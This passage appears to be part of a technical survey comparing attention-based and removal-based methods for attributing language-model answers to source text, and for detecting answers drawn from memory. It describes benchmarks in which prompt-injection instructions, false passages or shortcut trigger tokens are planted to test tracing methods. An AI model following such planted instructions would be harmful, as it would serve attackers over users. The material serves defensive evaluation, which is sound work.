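Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, control the amount of text more simply. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and compare the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The measure for each selection is:

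retention = [*s*(selection) − *s*(empty)] / [*s*(full text) − *s*(empty)]

where *s* is the model's score for its original prediction. The *win rate* is the share of random selections that retain less, so a method no better than chance gets about 50%.

They either deleted the other 80% of the tokens or replaced them with words from other examples. Replacement preserves the length of the text. In their example, a review calls a film gorgeous, witty and seductive. The model's score for "positive" is 0.78 with the full text and 0.50 with no text. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain after deletion, the score is 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. That beats 46 of the 50 random selections, a win rate of 92%. With replacement, the score is 0.61, the retention is 0.39 and the win rate is 68%.

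Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on four English classification tasks, using seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The choice between deletion and replacement could reverse the ranking of the two methods. On e-SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, attention had a win rate of 86.4% for Llama 3.2 with deletion, slightly ahead of gradients at 83.7%. With replacement, attention fell to 42.6%, worse than random, while gradients were almost unchanged at 83.4%.

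The ranking also depended on the task. With deletion, attention beat gradients for all seven models on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. Gradients did better for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI (97.2% against 85.2%) and for Mistral on news topics.

On the long IMDb reviews, the two methods were within 6 percentage points of each other for six of the seven models. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than replacement on short texts, but on IMDb replacement gave higher win rates for attention in four models. For Llama 3.2, attention's win rate was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Deleting four-fifths of a long review probably damages the text so badly that even a good selection loses much of its advantage.

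With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random, and 14 of these involved gradients. In some short reviews, the word "a" had the highest gradient score, while the adjectives counted for little. Such failures may not show in a raw score. When Basu and Chakraborty applied the method to steps of written reasoning, one set of selected steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but a win rate of only 20%, because removing other steps had just as large an effect.

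Win rates on e-SNLI had no detectable correlation with the evidence people had marked, which is a good reason not to substitute one test for the other. However, all four tasks were classification, and the attention scores were averages over every head and layer, so the results do not show how a carefully chosen attribution head would do on questions about documents.

### Cases with a known source

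To create a right answer for the test, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted the evidence themselves:

1. Add invented tokens to some of the training examples, with one token for each label, so that the token determines the label.
2. Train one model on the altered data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on examples where only the planted tokens predict the label. The first model should be right nearly every time and the second about half the time.
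4. Count how many of an attribution method's top tokens are the planted ones.

The models trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7%, and the others scored 50%, so the planted tokens were clearly responsible for the difference. For BERT, the gradient norm found at least 99% of the planted tokens in seven of nine combinations of dataset and planted pattern, while gradient × input found only 29–59%. For an older recurrent network, gradient × input found every planted token when a single token determined the label. On IMDb, it found only 35% when a second planted token also had to be present, so its success on the easiest pattern was a poor guide to its performance on the next one.

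Cases with planted tokens provide the firmest standard, but those tokens are much clearer evidence than most documents contain. The altered Space Needle passage provides a similar test for questions about documents. If the model answers "New York" and only one sentence names the city, a good method should return that sentence. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses four scenarios in which the model's use of the context is known beforehand. Other tests also control what the model has learned.

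Known cases should include some difficult ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trained models on fictitious facts to test training-data attribution and found that repeated documents and misleadingly similar wording consistently made the methods less accurate. Both are common in real document collections.

### The minimum a test should report

Every result should be reported with the score of a random selection of the same size. In the three-sentence example, a randomly picked sentence has an average top-1 drop of 0.19, so attention, at 0.12, does worse than chance. For sufficiency, where lower is better, the random average is 0.58, so leave-one-out, at 0.85, does worse than chance. Anyone who saw only one of these results might reject a useful method.

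A test should report at least one measure that removes the top sources, one that keeps only those sources, and the number of sources selected. It should use both deletion and replacement. If their results differ, Basu and Chakraborty recommend treating the gap as uncertainty about the attribution.

A test should also include cases with a known source, and confirm that the model used that source. For the altered Space Needle passage, this means asking the question again without the passage and checking that "New York" becomes unlikely.

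## Comparing internal and post-hoc methods on the same answers

Four research groups have run attention-based and post-hoc methods on the same answers. Each group designed one of the methods it tested and reported that this method did better than the others or about as well as the best. The groups used different measures and left out different competing methods, so counting the wins would be misleading.

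### One attention head against prompts, similarity and gradients

Basu and colleagues compared ATTNATTRIB, which uses the attention weights of a single head, with four alternatives. In the first, they prompted the model to write out the part of the context it needed to answer the question. In the second, they let the model answer, then asked for the evidence in a second prompt. The third found the sentence most similar to the answer, using an embedding model that earlier work had found to be among the best at retrieving evidence. The fourth computed a gradient for each answer token and returned the span containing the context token with the largest gradient.

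The researchers tested Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B on about 13,900 short-answer items from Natural Questions, NQ-Swap with both the original and the substituted answers, and HotpotQA questions that need at most one step of reasoning. They also used their own probe passages, but a good result there is weak evidence because they had used those passages to choose the attribution head. They measured agreement with the marked evidence as accuracy or, for HotpotQA, as an F1 score.

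ATTNATTRIB did better than the four alternatives on all the datasets, and its F1 score on HotpotQA was roughly 20% higher than theirs. Basu and colleagues do not say whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. Their appendix reports an F1 of 0.59 for Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA questions with one step. If that figure is comparable, the best alternative scored about 0.49 if the gain is relative, or 0.39 if it is in percentage points. An F1 of 0.59 means that even ATTNATTRIB often misses relevant evidence, returns irrelevant text, or both.

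Its accuracy stayed stable in longer documents for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. It fell for Vicuna, but that model can only take in 2,048 tokens.

The test omits important comparisons, including integrated gradients and removal methods such as ContextCite, which had appeared the year before. It also omits an average over all heads, so it doesn't show how much searching for a single head improved the results. Agreement with marked evidence measures whether a passage supports the answer, but doesn't show whether the passage contributed to it.

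### Learned coefficients against removal

AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head from the effects of removing text, so it is natural to compare it with removal itself. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry did this on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples each from CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions. They attributed each sentence of a response separately, first to single tokens and then to sentences. They compared AT2 with average attention, the gradient norm, and ContextCite's procedure with 32, 64, 128 or 256 random removals per example. They scored each method by its top-5 drop and LDS.

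AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient norm. It did about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. The removal procedure needs at least 32 forward passes to get similar results, so AT2 is at least 64 times faster per statement, not counting its training.

Both measures favour methods fitted to the effects of removing source text, as AT2 is, so AT2's lead over average attention and the gradient norm may be smaller on other measures. Its tie with ContextCite's removal procedure is more impressive, because that procedure fits its scores to the answer being tested.

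Two methods with similar average scores can disagree about a single answer. In one of the randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about which countries' cities Roissy Airport connects to. It named France and Belgium. With 256 removals, ContextCite's procedure highlighted only the words "as well as to Belgium", while AT2 also highlighted the words about other cities in France. In another example, Phi-3.5-mini compared the closing dates of two magazines. The removal scores were scattered over text about many unrelated magazines, while AT2 highlighted only the start of the entry on one of the two. The sources here were single tokens, so 256 removals may have been too few to separate them.

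Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also tested whether the attributions could improve the model's answers. For 4,000 HotpotQA questions, they kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Answers improved more with passages chosen by AT2 than with passages chosen by average attention or by 32 removals. They had trained AT2 on HotpotQA for this test, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar material. Basu and colleagues also improved question-answering performance, by up to 9%, when they added ATTNATTRIB's attributions to the prompt.

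### Answers whose source is known

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues) uses cases in which the answer reveals its source. One question asks where the football club Newport County is headquartered. Without a passage, the model answers "Newport". One passage places the headquarters in Ankara, and another links the club to Calgary. If the model has both passages and answers "Calgary", the Calgary passage was its source. The researchers kept only passages that contradicted what the model answered from memory.

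They compared four methods:

- *Feature ablation* replaces one token at a time with a padding token and measures the fall in the answer's logit.
- *Integrated gradients* here used 10 steps and a baseline made of padding tokens.
- *Last-layer attention* reads the head in the final layer that most favours the answer.
- *MechLight* also reads one head, but chooses it from any layer by its effect on the answer.

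The models were GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The datasets were World Capital, CounterFact, Fakepedia and ConflictQA.

Sun and colleagues measured whether a method found the answer in the passage by using the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer token has the highest score, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on. With one conflicting passage, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for feature ablation, while the mean for last-layer attention was 0.147. With two conflicting passages, the means were 0.526 for MechLight, 0.436 for integrated gradients and 0.162 for last-layer attention. Because the first comparison mostly uses medians and the second uses means, we can't conclude from the higher figures that two passages are easier than one.

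The gap between MechLight and last-layer attention is much larger than the gap between MechLight and integrated gradients. MechLight and last-layer attention each use a single attention head, so much of the gap between them probably comes from the choice of head. The heads that Basu and colleagues chose for ATTNATTRIB also lie below the final layer.

All four methods did worse on longer passages. On ConflictQA, they had trouble placing the answer even among the top ten tokens, and MechLight's head sometimes attended to generic words or to the question instead. The average passage lengths are 38 for World Capital, 45 for CounterFact, 593 for ConflictQA and 705 for Fakepedia. The unit appears to be characters, since a World Capital passage is a single sentence such as "The capital of Algeria is Sukhumi". If so, the longer passages average only 100 to 120 words, which is short by most standards.

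Part of the decline is expected because longer passages have more tokens to rank. If a method ranked tokens at random, the answer's reciprocal rank would average 0.29 with 10 tokens and 0.04 with 150. Sun and colleagues don't report a random ranking, so it is hard to tell how far the scores on the shortest passages exceed chance. Still, ranking the answer outside the top ten in a 120-word paragraph is a poor result for someone hoping to use the method on a contract.

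With two passages from the longer datasets, MechLight and last-layer attention tended to favour the earlier passage, while feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later one, nearer the question. Swapping the passages did not remove these biases. Running one method with each bias might therefore help, because if both point to the same passage, position alone is unlikely to explain the result.

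Sun and colleagues also tested how well each method's five highest context scores predicted which passage the model had used. MechLight did best, but its scores removed only 24.9% of the uncertainty, compared with 17.9% for feature ablation. Integrated gradients did poorly on this test, although it was second-best at finding the answer word. A method can evidently rank the right word highly without showing which of two documents mattered. One sentence in the paper's introduction lists MechLight and integrated gradients as the poor methods, but the results and conclusion list last-layer attention instead of MechLight.

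The ranking changes again on removal tests. Sun and colleagues ran eight comparisons across two models and two datasets, with either one or two passages. MechLight never had the best score for removing the top tokens, though in four comparisons it had the best score for keeping them.

### What MechLight needs to know

MechLight chooses a new head for every answer. For each head *h* it calculates

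*S*(*h*) = effect on the logit of the answer given − effect on the logit of the rival answer

and reads the head with the highest *S*. In the altered Space Needle case, a model that answers "New York" has "Seattle" as the rival, because that is its answer from memory. MechLight then reads the head that most favours "New York" over "Seattle". If the model answers "Seattle" instead, the two names change places.

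An ordinary user knows the model's answer but may not know the competing answer. To test whether the model used the context or its memory, the user can get the competing answer by asking again without the documents. But if the user wants to know which of two documents the model used, someone must first find the competing answer in the other document. In a contract of several hundred pages, this takes much of the reading that attribution was meant to save.

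The rule also fails in the most common case, where the passage is correct and the model has memorized the same answer. If that answer is "Seattle", the answer and its rival are the same word, so *S* is zero for every head and provides no basis for a choice. The same happens when two documents contain the same answer.

The comparison is uneven because MechLight used both the model's answer and the rival answer, while feature ablation, integrated gradients and last-layer attention used only the model's answer. Sun and colleagues did not test Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradients, which would have used both answers, with the rival as the foil. With one passage, integrated gradients came within 0.035 of MechLight without using the rival answer.

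The advantage probably matters even more for telling whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. When the model has answered from memory, MechLight selects a head that favours the remembered name over the one in the passage. Such a head is unlikely to attend much to the passage's answer, so MechLight's scores can differ between the two groups of answers partly because it picks different heads for them. Feature ablation lacks this advantage, yet it did slightly better when the passage was relevant but conflicting. Its scores removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty about the answer's source, compared with 16.5% for MechLight.

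It would be fairer to test a head chosen in advance on separate examples, as Basu and colleagues did, or one chosen from the given answer alone. MechLight's results are good evidence that some head in these models points to the source, but weaker evidence that a user could find that head without already knowing the possible answers.

### Tracing an answer to planted text

Wang and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing AttnTrace against nine other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AttnTrace averages attention over random subsets of the context. As in the tests of TracLLM, they planted either an instruction repeated in a long document (MuSiQue, NarrativeQA and QMSum) or a set of false texts among 50 retrieved passages (the other three datasets). Each method returned five texts. For seven of the ten methods, the table shows the share of these texts that contained planted material and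 the range of average times across the datasets.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.1–10.8 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.7–3.3 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.1–4.0 |
| Each text by itself | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.8–5.4 |
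| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 101.8–648.3 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 96.4–644.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 5.8–44.0 |

AttnTrace had the highest precision on five datasets and tied with TracLLM on NarrativeQA. Its lead over TracLLM was at most 5 percentage points for planted instructions and between 7 and 15 points for false texts. It was about 15 to 19 times faster than TracLLM. TracLLM's precision of 0.89 on Natural Questions matches the 89% that Wang and colleagues reported when they introduced the method.

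AttnTrace and TracLLM also performed similarly when two planted texts worked only in combination. Both found 98% of the planted instructions, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389. AttnTrace found 99% of the false texts, and TracLLM found 91%.

But testing each text by itself, which is also a post-hoc removal method, took between an eighth and a third as long as AttnTrace. Its precision was within 5 points of AttnTrace's for planted instructions but 9 to 18 points lower for false texts, and it is unreliable when texts affect the answer only in combination. It still outscored AT2 on all six datasets and matched or beat average attention on five.

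ContextCite was slow in this test largely because it was set to make 500 random removals. With 32, the number its designers often used, it would take about 26 seconds on MuSiQue instead of 411, close to AttnTrace's 22. Its precision would probably fall, since a document of 11,000 words is split into over 100 texts. The measured times therefore reflect this slow setting more than the time removal methods need in general.

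AT2's results are informative because a different group ran this test. AT2 beat average attention on the three datasets with planted instructions but lost to it by 9 to 24 points on the three with false texts. Wang and colleagues suspect that AT2 is weakened by repeated evidence and by attention heads whose usefulness depends on the task. Repeated evidence alone can't explain the reversal, because all six datasets had several planted texts per question. The task-dependent heads seem the likelier cause, so coefficients learned on general examples may not work on every kind of document.

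The gradient norm was barely better than chance on several datasets. On Natural Questions, five of the 50 passages were false, so a random choice would have a precision of 0.10, and the gradient norm scored 0.11. On MuSiQue, about six of some 115 texts contained planted material, so a random choice would score about 0.05, and the gradient norm scored 0.06. Its bias towards long texts does not explain these low scores, because the MuSiQue texts all had 100 words.

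AT2 was about three times as fast as the gradient norm on the long documents, but the two took almost the same time on the retrieved passages. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry had found a larger advantage, probably because they timed only the scoring step. Memory can matter as much as speed. With a context of 30,000 tokens, average attention needed 74.8 gigabytes of GPU memory, while AttnTrace needed 39.9 because it reads only 40% of the texts at a time.

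Wang and colleagues also used Llama's attention to trace answers written by other models. With three instructions planted in each MuSiQue document, AttnTrace found 92% of the texts behind GPT-5's answers. Removing the five highest-scored texts reduced the share of attacker-chosen answers from 60% to 0%. AttnTrace is a post-hoc method here, since the attention weights belong to a model that did not write the answer. Its success suggests that planted text stands out enough for one model's attention to identify what changed another model's answer. Ordinary evidence is likely to be harder to trace, because several sentences may fit the answer.

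### The results side by side

| Method | Models | Data | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTNATTRIB | Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap, Natural Questions, HotpotQA | Two kinds of prompt, sentence similarity, gradient | Agreement with marked evidence | Ahead on all three; F1 roughly 20% higher on HotpotQA |
| AT2 | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, Natural Questions | Average attention, gradient norm, 32 to 256 removals | Top-5 drop and LDS | Ahead of average attention and gradient norm; level with many removals |
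| MechLight | GPT2-XL, Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | World Capital, CounterFact, Fakepedia, ConflictQA | Feature ablation, integrated gradients, last-layer attention | Reciprocal rank of the answer | 0.345 against 0.310 for integrated gradients with one passage; 0.526 against 0.436 with two |
| AttnTrace | Llama-3.1-8B | Six datasets with planted text | Nine methods, including TracLLM, ContextCite, AT2 and gradient norm | Precision of five returned texts | 0.89 to 0.99, against 0.78 to 0.98 for TracLLM, which took 15 to 19 times as long |

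The most consistent result is that attention works better when the method chooses or weights the heads, layers or tokens it uses. AT2 usually beat a plain average by weighting the heads, MechLight beat last-layer attention by searching every layer, and AttnTrace beat the average by using only the highest-scoring tokens and smaller contexts. The exception is AT2 on false texts, so a selection that works on one kind of text can fail on another.

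Selected heads also beat plain gradients wherever researchers compared them, usually with less computation. But plain gradients are easy to beat if the gradient norm performs close to chance on long documents. Only one test included a stronger gradient method, integrated gradients. It used fewer steps than the method usually needs, yet integrated gradients still came fairly close to MechLight at finding the answer word. None of the four groups tested GIM or AttnLRP, although AttnLRP's success at locating answers on Mixtral suggests that it would be competitive with a selected head.

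The evidence against removal is mixed. AT2 matched it, AttnTrace did better on planted text, and ATTNATTRIB has not been compared with it. Removal generally takes more computation, but testing each passage alone is nearly as fast as reading attention and sometimes more accurate. The main comparisons all used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the ranking could differ for the much larger models that most people use.

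Someone checking a short answer from an open model can reasonably use a selected attention head or AT2 to find candidate sentences quickly. Running the model twice more, once without the top sentence and once with only that sentence, would then test the result directly. These two runs take far less computation than a full removal method, and the test doesn't depend on having chosen the right head.

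## Checking whether the answer came from memory instead

A selected attention head can find candidate sentences quickly, but it can't show that the answer depended on them. The hardest case is a document that states a fact the model already learned in training. If a passage correctly places the Space Needle in Seattle and the model answers "Seattle", the head will probably point to the sentence that names the city, and it might well do so even if the answer came from parametric memory.

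The heads that Basu and colleagues chose similarly attended strongly to the dash in passages where the model had to supply the answer from memory. Although the prompt included an instruction not to rely on previous knowledge, the model evidently did so anyway.

These passages don't state the answer, so they are not quite the hardest case. But a head that attends to an empty slot will very likely attend to that slot when it contains the right name.

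### Steering the model back to the document

A head that finds the right place in the passage even when the model is about to answer from memory can help redirect the model. Basu and colleagues steered the model this way and moved 92% of the answers from memory to the passage. Their intervention was strong because they multiplied the raw attention scores by 10 before softmax turned them into weights. If the dash has a raw score of 2 and nine other tokens have scores of 1, the dash gets 23% of the head's attention. Multiplying its score by 10 raises that share to almost 100%.

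When the passage contained only a dash, the model had to give up a correct answer to follow the passage, so the 92% measures control over the model, not improvement in its answers.

Adding the head's attributions to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 9%. It also worked better than context-aware decoding, which favours tokens that the context makes more probable.

Steering is useful for getting answers from the documents. But it works because the head attends to the passage even when the model isn't using it, so the head's attention is not proof that the passage contributed to the answer.

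### Removal scores after the model has learned the passages

Removal has the opposite weakness, since a passage that the model already knows may get a score near zero. To measure this effect, Trinh and colleagues collected 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and paired each with six passages. Three came from documents they used to fine-tune the models, and three came from documents they left out. They then scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, using both the original and fine-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

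After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards. TokenShapley's hardly moved, probably because it compares hidden states instead of measuring changes in the answer's probability. The order of the passages changed too. Trinh and colleagues compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning with *rank-biased overlap*:

overlap = (1 − ρ) Σ ρ^(*d* − 1) *A*(*d*)

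*A*(*d*) is the share of the top *d* passages that the two rankings have in common, and the sum runs over every depth *d*. With ρ = 0.5, agreement on the first passage gets half the weight, agreement on the first two gets a quarter, and so on. Identical rankings score 1. The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56.

Two random orderings of six passages would have an average overlap of about 0.33, so the lower figures mean that in some cases the ranking before fine-tuning barely predicted the ranking afterwards. Some of this instability may come from fine-tuning in general. Repeating the test with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much.

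Trinh and colleagues count a changed ranking as a failure. Whether it is one depends on the purpose of the score, as with the pandas page. A score meant to show whether the answer depends on the passage should change.

A second test used the scores to label each passage as learned or new. A passage with a low score counted as learned, on the assumption that the model could do without it. The test included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without documents and the original model did not. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on LLaMA 3 8B, where guessing would give 0.5. No other cut-off between high and low scores helped.

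This is strong evidence that a low score doesn't show that the model has learned a passage. It is weaker evidence about which source the model used, because the labels record only which set of documents a passage came from. A model that can already answer the question needs neither the learned passages nor the new ones, so both may get low scores.

### Changing a fact and asking again

Replacing a fact in the passage, as in the altered Space Needle example, gives a more direct test. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge turned it into a way to estimate how often models answer from memory:

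1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages. Skip the case if the number is also in the question.
2. Replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false number, label the claim as coming from the context. If it repeats the original number, label it as coming from memory. Otherwise, discard the case.

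When the date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967 in the context, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is false, but it came from the context. In another case, the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model wrote 1977, the true year, and cited three of those passages.

The table shows the share of claims labelled as coming from memory on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer answers.

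| Model | Answers from memory | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

The rate generally rises with size among the Qwen models, probably because larger models have learned more facts. Other factors also matter, since Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the context, so readers can't use the presence of a citation to tell which kind of answer they have.

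### What the rate depends on

The rate depends heavily on how far the false number is from the true one. By default, Abbas and colleagues moved a year by 18 to 40 years, which gave a rate of 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rate fell to 4.6% when they moved the year by only 2 to 5 years, and rose to 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200. A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly, and they concede that the test is better described as a measure of resistance to contradicting evidence. Small changes probably give the best indication of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

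An early version of the test also left passage titles unchanged. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then have 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 in the title would seem to have remembered it. Changing the titles to match the text, and discarding cases where the question contained the number, reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Anyone repeating the test on their own documents should check headings, captions and file names for the same problem.

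Qwen2.5-14B sometimes flagged the altered fact in its answer. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, but added that the date looked too high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, its answer gave both the true and the false number and disputed the source. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the context. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

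Three people judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the test's labels, and their majority vote matched the labels in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the test had assigned the answer to the context and the judges had assigned it to memory. Most of these answers followed the passage while objecting to it, so the labels may be right, but it is clearly harder to tell which source an answer came from when it mentions both.

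The test covers only claims with a number, and it discarded 19–24% of cases because the new answer contained neither the true nor the false number. On two other datasets, it found only three or four answers that came from memory, which is too few to say much about long explanations or lists.

### Looking for the difference without changing the text

Changing the text requires the model to generate a new answer for every claim. Abbas and colleagues used their labels to test whether methods that need less computation could identify which answers came from memory. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the context. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the six models.

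| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token divergence | Change in the probabilities at the disputed number without the context | 0.789 |
| Token entropy | Change in uncertainty at the disputed number without the context | 0.788 |
| ConSens | Change in how well the model predicts the answer without the context | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency | Whether a passage alone keeps the claim probable | 0.674 |
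| Sentence likelihood | Change in the sentence's probability without the context | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | Total effect of removing each passage | 0.615 |
| Leave-one-out, maximum | Largest effect of removing one passage | 0.613 |
| Necessity | Whether removing a passage makes the claim less probable | 0.594 |
| Entailment | Whether any passage implies the claim | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin | Difference in likelihood between competing answers | 0.462 |

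Most of these reimplement what each method measures. Abbas and colleagues also ran the published version of ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507.

Entailment checks were at chance for every model. *Cited but Unused* suggests that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. This explanation works well for ordinary documents but doesn't fit this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so the passages cited for answers from memory contradicted them. The entailment model should have detected the contradiction, but on Qwen2.5-7B it gave these claims a higher average score than the claims that matched their passages (0.329 against 0.214). It seems to have overlooked a changed number in a long passage, a separate weakness that is worrying for anyone checking dates or amounts.

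The two best methods analyze the number itself, where the model had to produce one specific answer. Most of the other words in the sentence are ones the model would have written anyway.

### Measuring the change in probabilities

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two sets of next-token probabilities. If *P* is the set with the context, *Q* the set without it, and *M* their average, then:

JSD = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

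KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in MIRAGE. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 bits for identical probability distributions to 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.95 with the passage and all other tokens together 0.05. If the probability of "Seattle" without the passage is 0.90, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is about 0.007 bits. If it is only 0.10, the divergence is about 0.62 bits. A small divergence suggests that the answer was already in the model's memory.

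This comparison requires running the model without the context too. With the context in place, the probability of the number and the model's uncertainty about it distinguished the two kinds of answer no better than chance in five of the six models, because a supporting passage makes the model confident whether or not it was confident before. This is a problem for any monitor that reads only the probabilities of the final answer.

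Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use the same divergence to score single sentences. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes each sentence in turn and adds up the divergence over all the tokens of the answer:

score(*i*) = Σ JSD[*p*(token | all sentences), *p*(token | all except sentence *i*)]

Like leave-one-out, it needs one run for each sentence and one for the full text, about 95 runs for an average MuSiQue question. Across three question-answering datasets and four models, its top sentence matched the marked evidence more often than the top sentences from ContextCite, MIRAGE and an earlier method that traces logits, with an average gain of about 10.7%. Like other tests against marked evidence, this one mainly measures whether the sentence supports the answer.

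Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as "low-evidence" when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they take to mean that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. In the example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the answer would get this flag even though the passage states it outright. Two sentences that both name Seattle could also each score close to zero. It would be safer to tell the user that the answer does not depend on any single sentence.

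### Knowing a fact and using it

The token-level methods have a limit that better measurement may not remove. Abbas and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the number without any documents. Of the 220 claims where it could, 29 (13.2%) came from memory according to the substitution test, compared with 6 (2.9%) of the 205 where it could not.

Knowing the fact made the model more than four times as likely to answer from memory, but it still followed the altered passage for 191 of the 220 known facts. The entropy measure mostly detects whether the model knew the fact. Its AUROC was 0.651 on the known facts, which a person would most want to check, compared with 0.812 on the others.

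The published figures are also for cases where someone has already pointed out the disputed number. On Qwen2.5-7B, a program reached an AUROC of 0.760 when given that number, but only 0.668 when it had to check every number in the answer.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Answers from memory are fairly rare, so even a reasonable detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 8.2% of claims come from memory, as measured for Qwen2.5-7B, and a detector catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 25% of the other claims. A method with an AUROC of 0.8 could achieve roughly these rates. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

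| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 57 | 25 | 82 |
| From the context | 230 | 688 | 918 |
| Total | 287 | 713 | 1,000 |

Only 57 of the 287 flags are correct, about one in five. Still, a flagged claim is more than twice as likely as an average one to come from memory. About 3.5% of the unflagged claims also come from memory. Reducing false alarms would help most. If the detector wrongly flagged only 5% of the claims that come from the context, more than half of its flags would be correct.

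Abbas and colleagues show that if missing an answer from memory is *c* times as harmful as a false alarm, such a detector helps only when more than 1/(1 + *c*) of its flags are correct. If one flag in five is correct, *c* has to be more than 4. That could be reasonable for an airline's refund rules, where a false alarm takes up a minute of a staff member's time and a missed answer could lead to a lawsuit against the company.

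In the paper's experiments, at most 45% of flags were correct, so flagging did not help any of the six models when a false flag and a missed one were equally harmful. With *c* = 5, flagging helped Qwen2.5-14B the most, reducing total harm by 46% when 35% of claims were flagged.

### Reading the source from hidden states

Abbas and colleagues tested only the model's output probabilities, and its internal states might contain more information. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from those states.

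Brink and colleagues trained a linear probe on Wikipedia passages to detect whether a model's answer came from the passage or from memory. They first tested whether the model could recall a name without the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the name, so that the model had to complete a sentence from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in. The probe used the hidden states at the first word of the completion or the last token of the name. It scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes. Classifiers that used only the text scored about 0.66, so the wording alone was enough to identify the source in some cases, but far from all.

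This training has a weakness that matters for facts in both sources. Every context example had the answer in the text and every memory example did not, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the answer was visible. Brink and colleagues ran three further tests on questions from SQuAD:

- When they paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe assigned 92% of the answers to memory. It was therefore not just detecting the presence of a passage.
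- When the irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer, accuracy fell to 0.724, so a visible answer did mislead the probe to some extent.
- When the model knew the fact and a relevant passage stated it, the probe assigned 87.1% of the answers to the context.

They take the third result as evidence that the probe does not simply detect stored knowledge, and the result does rule that out. They also conclude that models prefer the context when either the context or memory would be enough to answer. That may be true, but a probe that had learned to detect whether a relevant passage contains the answer would give much the same result, and there was no independent label to check the result against.

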